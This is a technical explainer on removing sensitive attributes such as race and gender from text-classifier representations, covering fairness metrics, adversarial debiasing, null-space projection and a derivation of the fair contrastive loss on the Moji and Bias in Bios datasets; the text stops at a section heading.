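# Contrastive debiasing of text classifiers: pulling together examples that differ in a sensitive attribute

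## Sensitive attributes in text classifiers and how their removal is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "happy" or "sad" for a tweet, or "surgeon" or "nurse" for a short biography. Most current classifiers work in two steps. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the text into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers called the text's representation or embedding. A much simpler classifier then computes the task label from that vector. The vector often also contains information about the race, gender or age of the text's author or the person it describes, even when the task doesn't require it. Such a characteristic is called a sensitive attribute, or in many papers a protected attribute. Contrastive debiasing is a family of training methods that try to remove this information from the vector. They add a term to the training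 loss that pulls together the vectors of examples whose sensitive attributes differ, so that the groups become hard to tell apart.

### From text to vector to label

Let $x$ be a text, $h$ its representation and $\hat{y}$ the predicted label. In the first trials of the method, reported in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021), a large pretrained language model with frozen weights converts $x$ into a vector. Two trainable layers of 300 units each convert that vector into $h$. A final layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each class from $h$ and rescales these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the remaining weights to lower the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the model gives high probability to the correct label.

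That loss does not include race or gender, but it does not discourage the classifier from using them either. Suppose that 80 per cent of the happy tweets in the training data come from one dialect group and 80 per cent of the sad ones from another. A classifier that used only dialect would label 80 per cent of the training tweets correctly, so training strengthens whatever in the vector encodes dialect.

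Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders to predict the sentiment of tweets, then trained a new network to predict the author's race from the resulting vectors. The new network was right 64.5 per cent of the time when the training data was balanced between the groups, and 73.5 per cent of the time when race correlated with sentiment. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The vectors therefore encode some information about race even when it has no correlation with the label, and more when it does. Pretrained encoders already contain a lot of information about sensitive attributes. Elazar and Goldberg recovered race with 84.7 per cent accuracy, gender with 67.2 and age with 67.1 from the vectors of DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji fits a sentence.

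Deleting the obvious clues to a sensitive attribute does not remove all information about it from a text. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from online biographies. They then drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and trained a network to predict gender from the remaining text, which it did with 68.2 per cent accuracy. The words it weighted most heavily included "women", "husband" and "mother". So many other words correlated somewhat with gender that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all.

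### Two goals

"Removing" a sensitive attribute can mean achieving either of two properties that Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. Representational fairness holds when nobody can recover the attribute from $h$, which matters for privacy whatever the classifier predicts. Empirical fairness holds when the classifier performs equally well for the different groups. This matters to people affected by its errors, such as a woman surgeon whom a recruiting tool classifies as a nurse.

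Much of the earlier work pursued the first goal and assumed that the second would follow. The 2022 paper tested this assumption and found it unreliable, for reasons that are partly clear from the definitions alone.

### Three criteria for equal treatment

Let $a \in \{0, 1\}$ be the sensitive attribute and $y$ the true label. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out three conditions that a binary prediction might meet.

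- Demographic parity: the prediction is independent of the attribute, so that $\Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0) = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1)$.
- Equalized odds: the prediction is independent of the attribute among examples with the same true label, so that $\Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0, y) = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1, y)$ both for $y=1$ and for $y=0$.
- Equal opportunity: the same equation, but only for $y=1$. Hardt and his co-authors had in mind cases where 1 is the outcome people want, such as a loan for someone who would repay it.

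The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true members of a class that the model classifies correctly. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly puts in the class. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates.

The criteria can conflict, as an invented example shows. A classifier must identify the surgeons from 100 biographies of men and 100 of women, where 50 of the men and 20 of the women are surgeons.

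| Classifier | Labelled "surgeon" (men / women) | True positive rate (men / women) | False positive rate (men / women) | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Selects equal numbers | 40% / 40% | 80% / 100% | 0% / 25% | Demographic parity |
| Finds equal shares of the surgeons | 45% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 10% / 30% | Equal opportunity |

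The flawless classifier fails demographic parity only because more of the men are surgeons. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, raise this objection to the criterion. They also object that demographic parity doesn't restrict who is selected within each group. A firm could select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and still pass as long as the percentages matched. The classifier that selects equal numbers does a mild version of this, since 20 of the 40 women it labels as surgeons are not surgeons.

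How do these criteria relate to hiding the attribute? Perfect concealment does guarantee demographic parity. The prediction is computed from $h$ and nothing else, so if $h$ carries no information about $a$, neither does $\hat{y}$. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg go further and offer a proof that equalized odds follows too, provided the data are balanced in both label and attribute. That proof fails. Take a classifier that labels every tweet from one group correctly and every tweet from the other group wrongly. In balanced data it predicts "happy" for half of each group, so its output gives no hint of who wrote the tweet, and an encoder whose vector held only that output would leak nothing. Yet the true positive rate is 100 per cent for one group and zero for the other. (The proof shows that two sums are equal and then treats their separate terms as equal.)

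The example is contrived, but it disproves the implication, and a more realistic version of the problem occurs in ordinary data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Null It Out* that hiding an attribute does not in general produce equalized odds or equal opportunity. They point out that gender may be unrecoverable across a whole set of biographies but still recoverable among the nurses, and these criteria depend on such subsets because they compare people with the same true label. The converse also fails, since a vector may contain a lot of information about gender that the final layer does not use.

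### The TPR gap

For a task with many classes, researchers usually measure unequal treatment class by class. The TPR gap for a class $y$ is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates:

$$\mathrm{GAP}_y = \left| \mathrm{TPR}_{a=0,\,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{a=1,\,y} \right|$$

One classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained correctly identified 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Such a gap can worsen an existing gender imbalance. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would see a profession even more male than it really is.

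To get a single figure, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, took the root mean square of the gaps over the set $Y$ of all classes:

$$\mathrm{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \mathrm{GAP}_y^2}$$

They preferred it to a plain average because squaring makes large gaps count for more. If two professions each have a gap of 10 points, the average and the root mean square are both 10. If the gaps are 0 and 20, the average is still 10, but the root mean square is 14.1. The root mean square does not show which group fares worse, and it gives a rare profession the same weight as a common one. The 2022 paper by Shen and colleagues instead reports $1-\mathrm{GAP}$ and calls it "fairness", so a higher number is better there.

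With two classes, a GAP of zero is equivalent to equalized odds, because the false positive rate for "happy" is the share of sad tweets that the model gets wrong. With 28 classes, a GAP of zero is a weaker condition than equalized odds, because the model could recognise equal shares of male and female surgeons but mislabel the remaining men as physicians and the remaining women as nurses.

The gap grows as the training data become more skewed. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on tweets, varying the share of happy tweets written in African American English and reversing the proportions for sad tweets. At 50 per cent, the difference in true positive rates was 0.19. It rose to 0.29 at 60 per cent, 0.38 at 70 and 0.45 at 80. Accuracy also rose, from 0.76 to 0.84, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the widening gap.

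### Leakage

The standard test of whether debiasing has removed a sensitive attribute from an encoder's vectors uses a separate classifier, called an attacker. After debiasing, researchers freeze the encoder, run texts through it, and train the attacker to predict the attribute from the vectors. The attacker's accuracy on texts it has not seen is the leakage. With two groups of equal size, the floor for leakage is 50 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing. If one group is larger, the floor is that group's share of the texts, because an attacker can reach that accuracy by always predicting the larger group.

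A low score may only mean that the attacker was weak. *Null It Out* introduces iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes from the vectors the direction that classifier relied on. When INLP was applied to the vectors of strongly gendered words, a linear attacker's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 49.3, about chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the same vectors 85 per cent of the time.

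The results that follow depend on the choice of attacker. The 2021 trials by Shen and colleagues used a linear attacker and measured leakage from both $h$ and the logits. The 2022 paper switched to a neural network after non-linear attackers recovered more in preliminary tests, but it still describes its figures as lower bounds.

The attacker's training data can also distort the measurement. If most of the happy tweets come from one group, an attacker can guess the group from the sentiment, so its success doesn't show what else the vector holds. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on balanced data for this reason. The 2021 trials trained the attacker on vectors from the skewed training tweets but tested it on balanced ones. An attacker trained this way can learn to rely on sentiment, which doesn't help it in the test, so the scores may somewhat understate the leakage.

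### Contrastive learning and its loss

Cross-entropy looks at each example separately and is indifferent to where the vectors lie relative to one another, as long as the labels come out right. Contrastive learning works on exactly those relative positions. It compares vectors by cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If every vector is first rescaled to length 1, the cosine is simply the dot product $u \cdot v$.

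Training then takes one example at a time as the anchor. The examples that ought to resemble it are its positives, the ones that ought to differ are its negatives, and the loss falls as the anchor moves towards the former and away from the latter. In the early work on images the positive was usually a cropped or recoloured copy of the anchor, and everything else in the batch served as a negative. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used the labels instead, so that every example with the anchor's label became a positive. In the form that the debiasing papers use, their supervised contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}$ is the sum of one term $\ell_i$ for each anchor $i$ in a batch of $N$ examples:

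$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\tau}$$

- $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, the small random portion of the data that the computer processes at each training step.
- $h_i$ is the representation of the anchor, rescaled to length 1, so that $s_{ij}$ is its cosine similarity to example $j$ divided by $\tau$.
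- $k \neq i$ means that the lower sum runs over all the other examples in the batch.
- $P_i$ is the set of those other examples that have the same label as the anchor, which makes them its positives; $|P_i|$ is their number.
- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that someone chooses before training.

The fraction is the positive's share of the anchor's total exponentiated similarity to the batch. When the positive is much closer to the anchor than everything else is, the fraction approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches zero. The minus sign turns the logarithm into a quantity to minimise, and dividing by $|P_i|$ averages over the positives. That average has to stay outside the logarithm. When Khosla and his co-authors moved it inside, accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, fell from 78.7 to 67.4 per cent.

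The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near neighbours. For an anchor with one positive at cosine 0.8 and one negative at 0.2, the loss is 0.44 at $\tau = 1$, so training keeps adjusting a pair that is already well separated. At $\tau = 0.1$ the loss is only 0.002. If the negative is instead at 0.9, closer than the positive, the loss is 0.74 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.31 at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on pairs that are still in the wrong order, although Khosla and colleagues, who used 0.1, warn that extremely low values make training numerically unstable. The loss is still commonly used for classification. For example, *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), a paper on classifying Nepali memes, applies a version with $\tau = 0.07$.

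The label in the formula does not have to be the task label. Contrastive debiasing computes the same loss on the sensitive attribute and reverses its sign. This gives the fair contrastive loss, which mixes the groups that the original loss would separate.

### Moji and Bias in Bios

Most of the trials use the same two datasets. The first, Moji, consists of English tweets, each labeled as happy or sad and as African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE).

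The dialect labels come from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried a location, and looked up the racial make-up of the census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, from which each tweet came. A statistical model then learned which words go with which neighbourhoods, and estimated how closely each tweet's language matched each demographic category. For example, the spelling "talmbout", for "talking about", was about 810 times as probable in the African American category as outside it. Elazar and Goldberg kept the tweets that the model assigned to a group with more than 80 per cent confidence. They used the emojis to label each tweet's sentiment, then deleted them from the text.

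Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, describe the version of the dataset that later work adopted. Of the training tweets, 40 per cent are happy and in African American English (AAE), 10 per cent are happy and in Standard American English (SAE), 10 per cent are sad and in AAE, and 40 per cent are sad and in SAE. The test set has equal parts of all four combinations. A classifier that predicted sentiment from dialect alone would therefore be 80 per cent accurate on the training set and 50 per cent accurate on the test set. Shen and colleagues used 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 each for development and testing.

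The "race" label in Moji is a guess from location and wording. Blodgett and her co-authors note that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American, and they call their neighbourhood figures a rough proxy for the author. Because a tweet's words helped determine its label, the label is unusually easy to recover from them, which Elazar and Goldberg call an extreme case. This labelling method accounts for part of the 92 per cent accuracy that Han and colleagues report for a linear attacker identifying the group from frozen DeepMoji vectors.

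The Bias in Bios dataset is closer to a real application. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave 397,340 biographies. Professor is the largest class, with 118,400 biographies, and rapper the smallest, with 1,406. The opening sentence provides the occupation label, and the classifier receives only the rest of the biography. Some of the pages have since gone offline, so the totals vary a little between papers. Shen and colleagues had about 257,000 biographies for training, 40,000 for development and 99,000 for testing.

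The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies. De-Arteaga and her co-authors consider these labels likely to be self-identified because people often write their own biographies in the third person, but they could not be sure who wrote each text. They also note that a binary label erases people who fit neither category.

Changes in accuracy mean different things on the two datasets. In Moji, the link between dialect and mood is artificial and absent from the test set, so a classifier that stops relying on dialect can become more accurate. In Bias in Bios, the professions have the same uneven mix of men and women in the test set as in the training set. Gender therefore still helps predict profession, and a method that removes it may lose accuracy.

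## Adversarial debiasing and the demographic signal it left in tweets

Before contrastive losses, the standard way to remove a sensitive attribute from an encoder's vectors was adversarial debiasing. It adds a second network, the adversary, and trains it to predict the attribute from the vector while training the encoder to make those predictions fail. The reasoning is that if even a well-trained network can't recover race from a tweet's vector, the task classifier can't rely on race either. In the main experiments on tweets, the adversaries ended up no better than guessing, but new networks trained on the same vectors could still recover the attribute.

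### One training step

The model has an encoder $E$, a task classifier $C$ and an adversary $A$. If the task is sentiment and the attribute is race, a training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns a batch of tweets into vectors.
2. The task classifier predicts each tweet's sentiment from its vector, and the adversary predicts the author's race from the same vector. Cross-entropy gives each of them a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$.
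3. Backpropagation computes the gradient of each loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The task classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$, and the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$.
4. The encoder's weights move in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$ and raises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$.

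The encoder and the adversary therefore need opposite updates from the same loss. Ganin and Lempitsky found a simple way to do this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), where the aim was to make a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. They put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the second network. When the model makes predictions, this layer passes the vector through unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ before the gradient reaches the encoder. Each encoder weight $w$ then changes by the rule

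$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}}{\partial w} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\partial w}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

The weight $\lambda$ determines which loss sets the direction of the update when the two conflict. Suppose that raising $w$ increases the task loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the bracket equals −0.3, so $w$ goes up, which makes race harder to predict but worsens the sentiment predictions. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the bracket equals 0.1, so $w$ goes down and both effects reverse.

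Taken together, these updates are an attempt to solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\max_{A}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(E, C) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(E, A)$$

Because of the minus sign, the adversary maximises this expression by minimising its own loss. The encoder minimises the expression by keeping the task loss low and the adversary's loss high.

### Why the training is unstable

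Ordinary training minimises a fixed loss, so a small enough step in the right direction lowers it. With an adversary, every update to the encoder changes the adversary's problem, and vice versa, so gradient steps can move both away from the solution. For example, suppose one player chooses $u$ to minimise $uv$ while the other chooses $v$ to maximise it. The solution is $u = v = 0$. But if both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, $u$ becomes $u - \eta v$ and $v$ becomes $v + \eta u$, so $u^2 + v^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step and the players spiral away from the solution.

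The adversary's loss also has no upper limit, so with a large $\lambda$ it can outweigh the task loss. The loss keeps growing as the adversary assigns more probability to the wrong value, but if the adversary is always wrong about a two-valued attribute, flipping its predictions recovers the attribute exactly.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, who applied the method in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), called it "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings made training diverge quickly. Elazar and Goldberg had similar trouble with tweets. At $\lambda = 5$ their sentiment classifier never rose above 50 per cent accuracy. With five adversaries at once, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the model could not learn the task.

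### What an attacker could still recover

Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial debiasing on two tasks, classifying a tweet's sentiment and detecting whether it had mentioned another user after they had deleted the user names. For race, they used 166,000 training tweets with the dialect labels described above. For gender and age, they used 160,000 tweets from a collection covering 436 Twitter users. Annotators had judged each user's gender from names and photographs, and had used a birth date or the start of a degree to sort users into ages 18 to 34 and 35 or over. The tweets were split evenly between the two groups and between the two task labels.

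The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and it produced a vector of 300 numbers. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same design as the adversary on the encoder's vectors. They trained the attacker and the adversary on the same tweets and tested both on the same development tweets. This was the hardest case for the attacker because the adversarial training had shaped these same vectors.

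For race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 per cent early on and stayed there. It was 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data, while the attacker reached 56.0 per cent. On 166,000 new tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7 per cent.

Without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy had been 64.5 per cent, so adversarial training eliminated 59 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The method removed less for the other pairs. Leakage of race from the mention task fell from 71.5 to 63.1 per cent, which is 39 per cent of the advantage. The advantage fell by 22 per cent for age and by only 16 per cent for gender. Task accuracy fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

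Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer to between 500 and 8,000 units, set $\lambda$ to values between 0.5 and 5, and trained two, three or five adversaries together from different random starting weights. They also repeated the race experiment on skewed data, with the same 80/20 split as Moji's training tweets. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in each case, or its lowest accuracy where they tried several settings.

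| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Race (sentiment task, skewed data) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 60.6% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, larger | 56.2% | 63.8% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| One, different λ | 56.8% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several together | 54.8% | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No single change was best in every case. Larger adversaries helped with gender and age but not with race, and one with 5,000 units left age easier to recover than no adversary (60.2 per cent). Groups of adversaries were the most reliable option, but only when there were five of them. On the skewed data, two adversaries left a leakage of 70.8 per cent, ten points more than one did. Five reduced it to 58.6 per cent, but sentiment accuracy was 71.5 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent without an adversary.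 The last three rows also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they show the lowest of several noisy results.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The attacker and the adversary had the same design and data, so the difference between 56 and 49 per cent can't be due to a more powerful attacker. It arises because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary is learning. Suppose the first number in each vector is positive for one group and negative for the other, and the adversary has learned this rule. If training then flips the sign of that number, the adversary will misclassify every tweet, although race is as easy to predict from the vectors as before. By the time the adversary has adjusted, the encoder may have changed again. The adversary's accuracy can therefore stay around 50 per cent throughout training even if the vectors have lost no information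 about race.

In the min-max problem, removing the sensitive attribute requires $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to be high for the best possible adversary against the final encoder. During training, we observe only the loss of the current adversary, which gets one small update at each step. An attacker has an easier task because it learns from vectors that no longer change.

Another possible explanation is overfitting: the encoder and the adversary might have removed all of the demographic signal from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training attackers on the vectors of 90 per cent of the training tweets and testing them on the rest. The attackers were right between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent of the time, so some of the signal remained in the training tweets too.

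Some of the remaining signal seems to come from rare words. The researchers trained ten encoders and ten attackers, and looked for tweets whose group at least nine attackers identified correctly. Several contained unusual words that hint at the group, such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Words in the tweets on which the attackers agreed were significantly less frequent than words in tweets on which they split evenly. The vector of a word that rarely appears in training gets few updates, so adversarial training has little opportunity to remove the signal from it. But the LSTM was a larger source of leakage than the word vectors. The attacker reached 59.3 per cent accuracy when the researchers combined the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the LSTM of a well-guarded one, and 67.8 per cent when they combined the leaky LSTM with the guarded word vectors.

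### Three adversaries that look for different things

Han and colleagues found that adversaries tend to learn similar features even when they start from different weights. When they do, three adversaries are little better than one. Han and colleagues added a penalty to counter this, and the resulting ensemble became the main adversarial method in later comparisons with contrastive losses.

Each adversary $i$ first computes its own hidden features from $h$, and then predicts race from them. For a batch of tweets, these features form a matrix $H_i$ with a row for each tweet and a column for each feature. The penalty is

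$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diff}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\lVert H_i^{\top} H_j \right\rVert_F^2.$$

The entries of $H_i^{\top} H_j$ are the dot products between each feature of adversary $i$ and each feature of adversary $j$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of their squares. The sum is zero when every feature of one adversary is orthogonal (at right angles) to every feature of the others. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes the adversaries to use different clues, and the encoder has to hide all of those clues.

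The test used the skewed version of Moji, a frozen DeepMoji encoder with two trainable layers on top, and a linear attacker. Each figure is the average over ten runs ± the standard deviation.

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Leakage from $h$ | Leakage from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.3 | 66.6% | 66.2% |
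| One adversary | 74.3% ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three adversaries with the penalty | 74.5% ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The penalty reduced the TPR gap by about a third compared with the plain ensemble, and roughly halved the gap's variation between runs. All three adversarial methods also raised accuracy, as expected on a balanced test set where dialect does not help prediction. Yet race was almost as easy to recover from $h$ as before. Leakage from the output fell by nine points, so the methods mainly changed how the final layer used the information about race.

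Much more information survived here than in the earlier experiments because Elazar and Goldberg trained their whole encoder against the adversary, whereas Han and colleagues could change only the two upper layers. Han and colleagues concluded that the pretrained encoder would need adversarial fine-tuning to have any chance of producing unbiased vectors, and that none of the methods they tested gave meaningful privacy.

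The ensemble still needs careful tuning. With one adversary, accuracy rose for both groups and the gaps shrank as $\lambda$ increased from 0.01 to about 1, but the model became more biased again when $\lambda$ exceeded roughly 16. When $\lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}$ was too large, the adversaries did not learn to predict race. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three did not help substantially.

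### Iterative null-space projection

INLP, the other standard comparison, avoids adversarial training because it works on finished vectors. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, which relies on a single direction $w$ when the attribute has two values. Multiplying every vector by $I - ww^{\top}/\lVert w \rVert^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, removes the component along that direction. For the BERT vectors of the biographies, *Null It Out* used 300 rounds. It trained each classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession, so that gender would become hard to recover within professions as well as overall. This cut the root-mean-square TPR gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. On tweets with an 80 per cent skew, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy dropped from 84 to 67 per cent. The many rounds may be unnecessary.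 *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection protects word vectors comparably against linear attackers while changing the rest of the space less. Neither version is designed to stop a non-linear attacker.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Better encoders have not made adversarial training more predictable. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) applied an adversarial method from Han's group to Bias in Bios, using vectors from an encoder built on the language model Mistral-7B. Without debiasing, an attacker recovered gender with 97.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Adversarial training lowered the attacker's average accuracy to 89.1 per cent but raised the standard deviation to 8.0, so the attacker might reach about 81 per cent on one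 run and 97 on another. Adding balanced training, which evens out the groups in the training data, lowered the average to 86.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The TPR gap varied much less between runs, falling from 13.9 points to 9.7 with the adversary and to 8.6 with balanced training as well, while the classifier lost about one point of accuracy.

In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a study of speech recordings, gradient reversal reduced the demographic information that linear attackers could recover, but non-linear attackers could still recover some. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 also increased the speaker verification error rate from 23.8 to 29.2 per cent.

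Removal is still incomplete in text too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested older methods on fine-tuned BERT vectors with several non-linear attackers and scored each method by its most successful attacker. One of these methods, from *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), inserts an extra network between the encoder and the task classifier and trains it against an adversary. Even the best of the older methods left the attacker 12 points above chance for race on the mention task, 13 for race on the sentiment task and 14 for gender in the biographies. In a review of earlier work, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also describe adversarial removal as often incomplete and potentially unstable in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

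The leftover signal can be avoided. Akbari and colleagues replaced the adversary with a statistical measure of dependence between the vectors and the attribute, calculated directly from a batch without training a second network. Their method brought the non-linear attackers down to about chance on both tweet tasks, with little loss of task accuracy when it could use the task labels.

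## The fair contrastive loss, step by step

In 2021 Shen and colleagues replaced the adversary with a loss that depends only on the similarities between the vectors in a batch and on the examples' labels. This loss requires no second network and adds no weights to the model.

### Three terms

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} + \beta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}\right).$$

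- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy of the task predictions.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}$ is the supervised contrastive loss computed on the task labels. The positives of a happy tweet are the other happy tweets in the batch.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}$ is the same loss computed on the sensitive attribute. The positives of a tweet in African American English (AAE) are the other AAE tweets, whatever their mood.
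- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the researchers choose before training.

Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}$ gathers the happy tweets in one region and the sad tweets in another. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}$ would separate the two dialects in the same way, so the objective subtracts this loss, and training mixes the dialects. Maximising such a loss predates its use for fairness. Khosla and colleagues mention earlier work that maximised a closely related loss to entangle the representations inside a network.

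Both contrastive terms have the same weight $\beta$, which greatly affects what the loss does. A 2022 version gives them separate weights, but Shen and colleagues set them equal because the terms are similar in concept and size, and their preliminary experiments supported the choice.

### Reversing the sign

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the contrastive loss of one anchor $i$ splits into two parts:

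$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}} \;-\; \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} s_{ij}.$$

As before, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine divided by the temperature $\tau$, and $P_i$ is the set of positives. The first part grows with the anchor's similarity to everything in the batch. The second part subtracts the anchor's average similarity to its positives.

Now let $w_{ij}$ be example $j$'s share of the anchor's total exponentiated similarity, also called its softmax weight:

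$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The derivative of $\ell_i$ with respect to $s_{ij}$ is $w_{ij}$ for a negative and $w_{ij} - 1/|P_i|$ for a positive, which matches Khosla and colleagues' published gradient. Gradient descent moves each similarity in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, so the ordinary loss pushes negatives away and usually pulls positives closer.

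The minus sign in front of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}$ reverses both movements. If $G_i$ is the set of other examples in the anchor's demographic group, descent on the attribute term changes $s_{ij}$ in proportion to

$$\begin{cases} w_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ has a different attribute (a pull),}\\[2pt] w_{ij} - \dfrac{1}{|G_i|} & \text{if } j \text{ has the same attribute (usually a push).}\end{cases}$$

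These movements sum to zero, because the softmax weights add up to 1 and so do the $|G_i|$ fractions.

The attribute term's push turns into a pull when a same-attribute example's softmax weight is greater than one divided by the number of same-attribute examples. Suppose that $\tau = 0.5$ and the anchor has two neighbours in its own dialect, at cosines 0.9 and 0, and one in the other dialect, at cosine 0. Their softmax weights are 0.75, 0.12 and 0.12. An even share for the two same-dialect neighbours is 0.5 each, so the attribute term pulls the nearest one even closer to the anchor, with strength $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

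The pull between dialects is also strongest for examples that are already close to the anchor, and it fades quickly with distance. At $\tau = 0.1$, a tweet at cosine similarity 0 to the anchor is pulled about 3,000 times less strongly than one at 0.8. If the dialects start out in separate regions, the reversed loss by itself barely draws them together. The ordinary contrastive loss concentrates on the pairs that most need correcting, and reversing its sign removes this advantage.

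The reversed loss has an upper bound, unlike an adversary's loss. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $\ell_i$ is at most $\log(N-1) + 2/\tau$ in a batch of $N$ examples. For 1,024 tweets, this bound is about 11 at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 207 at $\tau = 0.01$.

### One anchor and three neighbours

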